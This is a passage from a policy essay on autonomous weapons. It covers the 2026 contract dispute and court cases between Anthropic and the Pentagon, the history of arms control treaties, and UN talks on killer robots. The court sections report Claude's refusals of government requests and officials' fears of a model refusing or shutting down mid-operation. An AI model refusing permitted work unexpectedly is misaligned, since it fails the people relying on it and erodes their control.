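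The objection that definitions become outdated is harder to answer. The phrase "select and engage targets" is fairly durable because it describes what a weapon does rather than how it is built. But its meaning is less clear for a network in which one program finds a truck, another ranks it and a third assigns a drone. Bondar and Mande want the Directive to solve this problem. Congress could ask whether any part of a system can cause an attack on a target that no person selected. That test would cover the network but not software for ordering fuel.

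### The limits Anthropic set

Companies can set limits faster than Congress, as long as the Pentagon wants what they sell. US intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

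The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

In the fall of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January 2026 strategy then made similar language mandatory in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and lethal autonomy.

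In emails with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons. Amodei wrote that Claude could not conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He said that Anthropic based its proposals on its understanding of its models' failures and was not second-guessing the department's expertise. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

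The Pentagon objected to a company having any say at all. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander under missile attack can't wait for a company to answer a call. But the department would have needed to call only for the two prohibited uses, and Amodei wrote publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

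The Pentagon and Anthropic were closer on the uses themselves than their language suggests. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in using AI to "develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD. If that was firm policy, the Pentagon would have given up little by accepting Anthropic's terms. But the Directive allows such weapons, and a department that might want them later had a reason to refuse a lasting promise.

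### The government's measures

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. On 26 February Amodei answered that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

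The government then took several steps within a week:

- President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out.
- Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, using two different laws.
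- The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from the department's systems within 180 days.

Michael gave the rationale in a four-page memo, writing that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation and that the department would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party". As evidence of hostility, he cited the company's conduct in the press and an occasion when its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

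Some of the government's behavior is hard to reconcile with the memo. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. The government could reply that a customer may want a product and still distrust its terms. That would explain the continued talks better than it would explain the claim that the company might sabotage its software.

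### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and won only one of the cases. The laws list similar dangers but differ on who has to cause them.

| | Section 3252 of the defense code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | Much the same, but also "otherwise manipulate" the product |
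| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld, 2–1, on 25 September 2026 |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair process. She also ruled that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a risk. Undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access a deployed model. A deployed Claude model doesn't change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The law did not allow Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

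Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority that Anthropic's training, which stops Claude from performing certain tasks, "manipulates" the product, and that the law doesn't require a bad motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court also cited Claude's refusals of government requests, which Anthropic had later resolved, and the possibility that the company could push updates. The majority also rejected the free-speech and fair-process claims.

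The New York Post's *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas raising the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. This is a legitimate military worry, because a model that refuses a request in the middle of an attack could lead to deaths, even if its developer meant no harm. But testing can look for this fault, and the contract terms did not cause it. Removing two lines from an agreement wouldn't change how the model behaves, and a model with no contractual limits could still refuse.

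Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply chain risk under the law, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The majority's reasoning could apply to much of the AI industry, because developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests. The government conceded before Lin that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The defense secretary would still have to find that a supplier poses a significant risk and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But suppliers would have little protection if courts accept those findings as readily as the D.C. Circuit did.

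Congress wrote section 3252 in 2010 because it feared attacks through foreign technology. Sixteen years later, two courts had to decide whether laws aimed at saboteurs covered an American company that had openly stated its terms, and the answer depended largely on the difference between "adversary" and "any person". The case shows that whoever drafts the rules on autonomous weapons should expect officials to use the wording in ways the drafters did not intend.

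### The present state of the dispute

The split between the two rulings leaves contractors in an awkward position. Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order against all business with Anthropic, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling still lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic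 Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to rehear the case because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon won't have to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's terms, and no court will have decided whether AI should control weapons.

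### NSPM-11 and the supplier's off switch

President Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, addresses the fear that Michael described. It requires that suppliers be unable to switch off AI that national security agencies depend on, and also covers ending contracts.

The rule against disablement makes sense for any army, because soldiers should not lose a tool in combat when a company changes its mind, goes bankrupt or suffers a cyberattack. According to the evidence before Lin, Claude already met this requirement, since Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model. The rule therefore would not have prevented the 2026 dispute, which was about what the Pentagon had promised not to do.

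A supplier's lack of access to its model after delivery also makes safety problems harder to fix. If the supplier discovers that the model misreads a certain kind of image, it can only warn the customer and offer a replacement. Contracts could require suppliers to report serious defects within a few days and require the Pentagon to record what it did about each one. The military would still decide how to respond, and commanders would know about the fault.

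When a supplier's terms don't suit the government, the ordinary remedy is to end the contract, and the government can cancel most of its contracts for convenience. Lin and Amodei both pointed to an orderly change of supplier as an option. Switching takes time and money, especially when a contractor has built Claude into its own products, but it is far milder than excluding a company from a whole class of work and doesn't require accusing the company of sabotage.

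### What other suppliers accept

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement, which reportedly included a "safety layer". In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called this layer "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about the issues. He was criticizing a direct competitor on the day he lost the government's business, so his judgment needs independent support.

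A promise to allow only lawful uses adds little protection against autonomous weapons, because such weapons are lawful in the United States. A contract could tie a supplier's limits to Pentagon policy, but the department could then loosen those limits by rewriting the policy. In both cases, the real limit would have to come from a law like the Senate committee's draft. A technical safeguard that blocked certain requests could achieve more, but after the D.C. Circuit's ruling a supplier might wonder whether adding one counts as manipulating the product.

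### Companies or elected officials

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, objected that Lin's ruling ignores the uncertainty a supplier creates when it "reserves control over lawful military uses" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). His point also applies beyond this dispute. Voters can't remove a chief executive. If suppliers set different terms, a commander's options depend on whose software is installed. A company can also drop its principles when it needs revenue, and it might as easily impose terms that favor its politics.

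Supplier limits are also a weak safeguard for the public. They apply only to one company's product, and the Pentagon can buy another or build its own. Anthropic couldn't check whether the Pentagon was keeping its promises.

The two limits Anthropic defended have different justifications, though. Its limit on lethal autonomy was partly a claim about what its model could do. An aircraft maker that tells an air force how much weight a wing can carry is not vetoing the air force's operations. The developer has seen how its model fails, and the Pentagon can test the claim and come back when a newer model does better. The limit on surveillance depended much more on the view that the law is out of date. Anthropic may well be right, but it is legislators' job to decide what the law should be. A company may still criticize the government and refuse its business, as Thayer himself accepts.

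Congress is the better body to set general limits, since its rules would apply to every supplier and to the Pentagon's own software. Until it does, the limits depend on negotiations between officials and executives that the public mostly can't see. It would help if suppliers stated in writing what their models can't reliably do, the testing office checked those statements, and the results went to the armed services committees.

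This would only work if suppliers felt safe giving honest answers. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's measures could discourage professional debate about the risks. A company will probably describe fewer weaknesses if it expects to lose all its government work for describing one in public.

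Members of Congress may also find it harder to get answers directly from contractors. President Trump has ordered federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their government work and to coordinate their responses with it, according to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*. Smith plans to bring back an investigations subcommittee in 2027 and to examine the Pentagon's contracts with private companies. Committees can subpoena a company that doesn't answer, but a drone maker could release several new versions of its software before a court fight over the subpoena ends.

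## What past arms control shows

American laws and contracts bind only American forces. To limit the weapons China and Russia field, the United States would need arms control, an agreement between states to restrict the development, number or use of weapons. Such agreements are rare, and while enemies kept some of them through a world war, they abandoned others within weeks.

### When limits hold

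In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) reviewed about 40 attempts to limit weapons, from ancient rules against poisoned arrows to the modern ban on cluster munitions. They argue that a limit succeeds when states want it and can make it work.

Whether states want to limit a weapon depends on how they weigh its usefulness against how horrible or destabilizing it is. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than poison gas, but they are also much more useful, so the nuclear powers have kept their arsenals while most states have given up gas.

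Making a limit work is easier under four conditions:

- The line between what is allowed and what is banned is clear.
- Forces can obey the limit in a real war.
- Each party can see whether the others are complying, through inspectors, satellites or simply by watching the battlefield.
- Only a few states have to agree.

Scharre and Lamberth argue that armies keep their promises during a war mainly because they fear the enemy will respond in kind. Whether a promise is legally binding seems to matter little. Countries have broken binding treaties, while the United States and the Soviet Union both canceled anti-satellite weapons programs in the 1980s without any agreement.

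Among these conditions, the legal scholar Sean Watts gives the most weight to a weapon's effectiveness, and he adds that states rarely give up weapons they have already built into their forces. *Which norms matter?* (Legro 1997) offers a rival explanation based on military culture. On this account, an army whose officers have never planned to use gas will be slow to use it, whatever its government has signed. If this is right, the wording of a treaty may matter less than what officers train to do.

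### Submarines and merchant ships

Under the traditional law of the sea, a warship could sink an enemy merchant ship only after warning it and getting its crew to safety. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 and a protocol of 1936 applied this rule to submarines. But submarines depend on hiding, and one that surfaced to give a warning could be rammed or shot at. It also had no room for a rescued crew.

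Negotiators had already seen the rule fail in the First World War. German submarines mostly obeyed it at first. Britain armed its merchant ships and told their captains they could treat any approaching submarine as hostile, and by 1917 Germany was sinking ships without warning. Britain proposed banning submarines altogether at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, but France and other countries refused.

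On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered German submarines to follow the rule. Britain armed its merchant ships again, and even unarmed ships could radio a submarine's position to the British navy. Germany loosened its orders within weeks. Hours after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

This rule failed because submarine crews who obeyed it could die, and because merchant ships that fought back or reported submarines' positions no longer looked like civilian vessels. Inspectors would not have saved it, since nobody could hide the sinkings.

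### Poison gas

A declaration signed at The Hague in 1899 banned projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry it to the French and British lines. Germany argued that a canister is not a projectile. Britain and France protested and then used gas themselves. By the end of the war the two sides had fired 66 million gas shells. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1% of the war's dead, and had little effect on the outcome.

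The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed the loophole by banning all use of gas in war. It provided for no inspections and let countries keep their stocks. Many declared they would stop observing it if an enemy used gas first. All the major powers had gas when the Second World War began, but they hardly used it on the battlefield. Japan used some against China, which had none. Germany murdered people with gas in the Holocaust but did not use it against armies that could retaliate with gas. Britain planned to use gas if Germany invaded, so the treaty alone was not stopping it.

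The treaty did provide a line that everyone could recognize. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a rule of "no gas" avoided the questions that "some gas" would have raised about how much, where and against whom.

Attempts to spare cities from bombing had no clear line between permitted and forbidden attacks. Britain and Germany both tried at first to avoid bombing each other's civilians, but they allowed attacks on military targets near cities, and their bombers were very inaccurate. On 24 August 1940 German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Germany began the Blitz. The navigation error helped end a limit that both governments had wanted. Gas was less prone to this kind of accident because leaders kept it in storage under central control.

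The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned possession of chemical weapons and set up an international inspectorate to verify compliance. Inspectors had verified the destruction of 99% of declared stockpiles by 2022, and the United States destroyed the last of its own in 2023. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that none had taken place.

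Inspection has not ended the use of chemical weapons. Syria used gas both before and after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. A War on the Rocks article says countries have often broken the norm against chemical weapons with few international repercussions. The inspectorate responded quickly when Britain asked it to investigate the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal, but it stayed passive over alleged chemical attacks by Sudan. Inspectors can confirm that a stockpile is gone, but governments must decide whether to punish a violation.

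### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling germ weapons. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while building a huge secret weapons program, which continued into the 1990s. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the military site was the source, but Russia did not admit the military's role until 1992.

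The ban on germ weapons had a clear line and covered a weapon that most governments considered horrible and hard to control. But outsiders could not see inside laboratories, where work on a weapon can look much like work on a vaccine. Fear of retaliation could do little to enforce the ban, since countries cannot respond to a violation they have not confirmed. Scharre and Lamberth still rate the ban as generally successful, with exceptions. That is reasonable given that countries have not used germ weapons in battle, but it is generous about how far they gave them up.

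### Blinding lasers

In 1995 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) banned laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies had not yet used such weapons, and Scharre and Lamberth report that none has fielded them since. The ban does not provide for inspections.

The ban on blinding lasers restricts armies only a little, since they may still use "dazzlers" that blind an enemy temporarily. It also defines the banned weapons by their purpose instead of their power or wavelength, so better lasers have not made it obsolete. But purpose is difficult to check. An army could build a laser to burn out cameras, know that it would also blind soldiers, and claim that it was not designed to do so. The ban has not yet been tested in a war in which one side thought a blinding laser would make much difference.

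### Anti-personnel mines

The CCW's 1980 rules required armies to protect civilians from mines, for example by marking minefields. Many armies ignored the rules. By the mid-1990s, more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries.

Campaigners wanted a ban on antipersonnel mines, but members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) could not reach the necessary consensus. Canada invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997. It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of mines that a person sets off, while mines designed for vehicles remain legal. Members report on the destruction of their stocks, but the treaty has no permanent inspectorate.

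The treaty banning landmines achieved a great deal, but it has begun to lose members. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. Mines were killing or injuring about 25,000 people a year in 1999, according to Mediafax's *O armă interzisă de zeci de ani revine în Europa*. In 2025, mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people, the highest number since 2020.

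Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine ban treaty at the end of 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. They were the first countries to withdraw. All five border Russia, which never joined and has mined Ukraine on a huge scale. Poland is moving to buy almost 15 million mines, according to a campaign report quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*.

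Polish officials argued that obeying humanitarian limits Russia ignores would leave their country at a dangerous disadvantage. UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention* quotes Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, a senior member of parliament, as saying that Ukraine had slowed the 2022 invasion with almost three million anti-personnel mines. That number is doubtful, since Human Rights Watch wrote in June 2022 that it had no credible information that Ukrainian forces had used such mines in violation of the treaty. But her broader argument doesn't depend on the number, because minefields can slow an advancing army.

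Ukraine, which is still a member of the Mine Ban Treaty, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty while it fought Russia. It has since used new anti-personnel mines, including some delivered by drones. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and a country at war cannot leave, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. The drafters wanted to stop members from leaving when they were most tempted to use mines. Ukraine's decision suggests that a ban on wartime withdrawal has little effect on a country that believes its survival is at stake.

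Lebanon, by contrast, joined the treaty in May 2026, during a conflict. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) presents this as a model for other states. But Lebanon probably gave up less by joining than Poland would have by staying in the treaty, because Lebanon says it has never produced or exported antipersonnel mines, and it suffers badly from those already in its soil.

### American mines outside the treaty

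The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but for years it behaved almost as if it had. According to Just Security, it disclosed in 2014 that it had used only one anti-personnel munition since 1991, in Afghanistan in 2002. It then promised not to use anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula. Campaigners probably contributed to this restraint by stigmatizing mines, though the United States also fought few wars in that period that required holding a long front line.

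This restraint rested on presidential policy, which has changed repeatedly. The first Trump administration dropped the geographic limit in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In November 2024, President Biden agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin explained the change by saying that Russia was now leading its attacks with soldiers on foot instead of armored vehicles, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Cites Changing Russian Tactics as Reason for Reversing Landmine Policy* (2024).

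In December 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth removed the geographic limits again and let regional commanders authorize the use of mines. His memo (Department of War, 2025) kept the requirement that American mines destroy themselves within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates them if self-destruction fails. The memo was an interim policy and called for a recommended replacement within 90 days, but as far as the public record shows, the Pentagon has not issued a final policy.

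Hegseth's memo bears on a dispute about whether to ban weapons or regulate them. Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans usually work better than rules on use, and they call the CCW's mine rules a failure. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment in the Yale Law Journal, uses the stricter 1996 version of those rules to argue that regulation would work better than a ban. The United States accepts the 1996 rules, and Hegseth cited them as binding, so regulation limits a major power that never joined the mine ban. But Russia has also accepted the rules, and they have done little to restrain it in Ukraine.

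### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. These missiles could reach their targets so quickly that leaders would have had very little time to judge a warning. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them.

Inspectors visited bases and watched the missiles being destroyed. They also kept a permanent watch outside one missile plant in each country. The Soviet plant, at Votkinsk, made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage closely resembled that of a banned one, so American inspectors had to check what left the plant. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the researcher Hickey concluded from the treaty that verification depends on being able to tell permitted systems from banned ones.

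The inspections ended in 2001, as scheduled. Russia later tested a missile that violated the ban. American intelligence found the violation without inspectors, and the United States formally accused Russia in 2014. The American response over the next five years did not persuade Russia to give up the missile, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

China had also become a problem for both sides. The treaty had worked well while theirs were the only missiles that mattered, but China was not a party and could build as many of these missiles as it liked. Russia complained about this in 2007, and American strategists later raised the same concern.

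### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

Some agreements limit military behavior without limiting weapons. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other, and in May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the two navies promised to keep a safe distance, signal their intentions and stop simulating attacks by pointing guns or missiles at each other's ships.

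Verification was easy because the endangered captain could see the violation and often photograph it. The navies passed complaints through their attachés and discussed them privately at annual meetings, which kept many incidents from becoming public quarrels.

The agreement outlasted the Soviet Union, and dangerous encounters seem to have become less common, though relations between the two countries also improved in the early 1970s. It didn't prevent every collision. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in a dispute over whether the American ships had a right to be there.

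Both navies had good reasons to comply, since neither gave up a ship or a missile, and a captain who behaved recklessly could expect the same treatment the next day. Péczeli (2024) similarly argues that arms control can manage competition in emerging technologies without limiting their development. But agreements of this kind do little to slow an arms race or to protect anyone once a war has started.

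### The cases compared

| Limit | How countries could check it | Did it hold? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine rules, 1930 and 1936 | Sinkings were visible | No, collapsed in war | Obeying put submarines in danger |
| Gas projectiles, 1899 | Use was visible | No | Loophole; hope that gas would break a stalemate |
| Use of gas, 1925 | Use was visible | Mostly, on the battlefields of the Second World War | Fear of retaliation; a simple line |
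| Possession of chemical weapons, 1993 | Inspections | Mostly; Syria is the main exception | Low military value; verified destruction |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | No inspections | Not in the Soviet Union | Secret work was hard to detect |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | No inspections | Yes | Narrow ban; armies kept dazzlers |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Members' reports and outside monitors | Largely until 2025 | Stigma, then fear of Russia |
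| INF missiles, 1987 | Inspections until 2001, then intelligence | For more than 20 years | Two parties, then Russian cheating and China's absence |
| Incidents at sea, 1972 | Captains' reports and yearly meetings | Mostly | Low cost and shared danger |

### Whether limits cover only useless weapons

A common objection is that countries give up only weapons they don't need. Scharre and Lamberth partly agree, since many of the successful limits they studied cover weapons that are not particularly effective. But they point out that gas does have military uses. Even the threat of gas forces soldiers to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot.

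INF missiles are a stronger counterexample, because both countries had spent heavily on them and had them ready to fire. The two countries could give them up because each still had other missiles that could reach many of the same targets. Armies that gave up gas still had explosive shells, and those that gave up blinding lasers kept dazzlers. The sacrifice therefore depends on how much a weapon adds to what an army already has, which can change over time. Anti-personnel mines added little to Poland's defenses when an invasion seemed remote, but they add more now.

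Countries also have a reason to give up useful weapons when an arms race would leave both sides worse off. This was true of the missiles banned by the INF Treaty because they could strike with little warning.

Judging a weapon's usefulness after the fact is also partly circular. Armies that expect never to use a weapon don't improve it or train with it, so a successful ban can make the weapon look less useful than it might have become. But there is much truth in the objection, since none of the cases here shows a country in a major war giving up a weapon that its leaders believed would decide the outcome.

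### What so few cases can prove

Governments usually negotiate only when they think agreement is possible, which creates selection bias in the historical record. Suppose they consider 100 limits and attempt the 20 that look easiest, and 14 of those hold. A historian who studied those 20 would find a 70% success rate but learn almost nothing about how the other 80 would have fared.

Some successes were also very easy. Scharre and Lamberth's list includes bans on weapons on the moon and nuclear weapons on the seabed, where few governments had much reason to put them. Counting these alongside the ban on gas makes arms control look more effective than it is. There is also a bias in the other direction, because a government that quietly decides not to build a weapon may leave no record.

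The cases are not independent, either. Bans on gas and germ weapons both grew out of a much older taboo against poison, and the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated many of the Cold War agreements with each other. There are also too few cases to separate the causes, since five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways and the table above has nine rows. Scholars also already know how each case ended when they decide whether its rule was "clear". The Mine Ban Treaty counts as a simple ban, even though its definition of a mine has a complicated exception for anti-vehicle mines fitted with devices that can kill anyone who tries to move them.

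Past cases can disprove sweeping claims about arms control, but they are less useful for predicting the next agreement. The restraint over gas in the Second World War disproves the claim that limits always collapse in a total war, and the Soviet germ program disproves the claim that a clear ban with wide support is enough. Neither case shows how likely arms control is to work for a new weapon, especially one whose value nobody yet knows. Armies tried gas in 1915 partly because they hoped it might win the war. In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) thought states were unlikely to agree soon on specific rules for autonomous weapons because they were uncertain how effective the weapons would be.

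## Negotiating and verifying limits on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. They now roughly agree on a definition, but no treaty specifically limits these weapons. Supporters of a meaningful limit would have to persuade the main military powers to accept it and then find a way to verify compliance.

### The text agreed in September 2026

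A CCW group of government experts met for 30 days over three years and adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report sets out nonbinding elements of a possible agreement. They describe an autonomous weapon, confirm that the law of war applies to it, and call for human judgment and control over its use.

The description covers more weapons than the American one. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said the description depends on what a weapon "is capable of" and not on its purpose or main function. On his reading, a drone that can attack by itself is an autonomous weapon however its users operate it, but under the Directive it may still be semi-autonomous if they intend to approve every target.

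He also said that a weapon counts as autonomous if it chooses for itself within a class of targets, and that a "specific group of targets" must be one the attackers themselves have chosen. The Directive makes much the same distinction.

The group reached consensus partly by deleting material from its text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The final version doesn't mention design and development, ethical considerations, or whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. According to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Brazil complained that the group had also dropped the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. The Red Cross told the same meeting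 that the report mostly recalls general principles and lacks the operational guidance that developers and soldiers need.

The American objections are surprising because the Pentagon already requires much of the deleted text of itself. The Directive requires realistic testing and retesting after changes, and the Pentagon's AI principles include reliability and traceability. The United States may object less to these standards than to making them international duties, which would be harder to revise than a directive.

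### Two more years of talks

At the members' Review Conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting treaty negotiations, but the proposal failed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Members agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The experts will also recommend whether it should be binding, which is the main dispute and remains unsettled.

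Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding agreement is "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A year earlier, Article 36, a British group that campaigns for a treaty, had predicted in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* that Russia, the United States or others would probably veto negotiations or insist on something weaker than a legal instrument, which is close to what happened.

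The CCW decides by consensus, so majority support is not enough to start negotiations. By September, 76 states had declared support for negotiations, up from 42 in a joint statement a year earlier, described in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Seventy of the 76 belong to the convention, which has 128 members, so supporters made up about 55% of the membership.

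Support looks stronger in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In 2023, 152 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons and four voted against. The vote in 2024 was 166 to three. A 2025 resolution called on CCW members to finish their text "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). It received 156 votes in the Assembly's disarmament committee. The United States, which had supported the earlier resolutions, joined Russia in voting against it. In October 2026, 163 states backed a committee resolution that called for negotiating an instrument. These votes create no obligations, and many of the states that cast them have no autonomous weapons to give up.

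Supporters could leave the CCW and write a treaty among themselves, as opponents of landmines did in the 1990s. Singapore told the September meeting that a treaty would "hardly be considered effective" if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. South Africa wants negotiations but warned against moving them out of the CCW. A treaty without the United States, China and Russia would not directly limit the weapons those countries aim at one another. It could still stigmatize some weapons and discourage exports, though the mine ban's influence on American policy did not last.

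### What governments and campaigners want

American officials have said that the United States may have to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service. In March 2026 the United States and Russia both argued that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. In September the American delegation asked for several more years of work, with more meetings and subgroups on technical questions. It also proposed that states voluntarily tell one another how they apply the law of war to these weapons. The request for time may be sincere, since the questions are difficult, but the delay also lets the Pentagon field weapons before anyone agrees on limits.

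Russia told the September meeting that it sees no convincing arguments for new restrictions. It also called discussion in any other forum counterproductive, a position that preserves its veto. Israel stressed that the experts' report doesn't decide what kind of agreement should follow, and said it was ready to keep talking within the CCW.

Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or would accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which cites The Guardian. Ukraine's position is notable because it depends on drones and has suspended its obligations under the mine ban. But supporting talks commits Ukraine to little, because nobody has written the protocol and a final version might not restrict any of the drones it now uses.

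The Red Cross and the Stop Killer Robots coalition, the best-known campaign for a treaty, want broadly similar rules. Both would ban autonomous weapons that target people, are too unpredictable, or cannot be meaningfully controlled by people. They would restrict other autonomous weapons but not ban them.

### How China's definition narrows its ban

China told the September meeting that it supports developing rules within the CCW by consensus, but that reveals little about which rules it would accept. Its 2018 position paper is more specific and concerns lethal weapons that need no human intervention, that nobody can stop, and that kill indiscriminately and learn by themselves in unexpected ways.

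If a weapon must have all five of these characteristics to be banned, each one narrows the ban. The requirement that the weapon be indiscriminate narrows it most, because the law of war already forbids indiscriminate weapons. China's ban would therefore prohibit almost nothing that is legal now.

| Weapon | Does the 2026 description cover it? | Would China ban it? | Would the Red Cross ban it for targeting people? |
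|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's automatic gun against missiles | Yes | No | No |
| Tank-hunting drone with an off switch | Yes | No | No |
| Drone with an off switch that hunts soldiers on foot | Yes | No | Yes |
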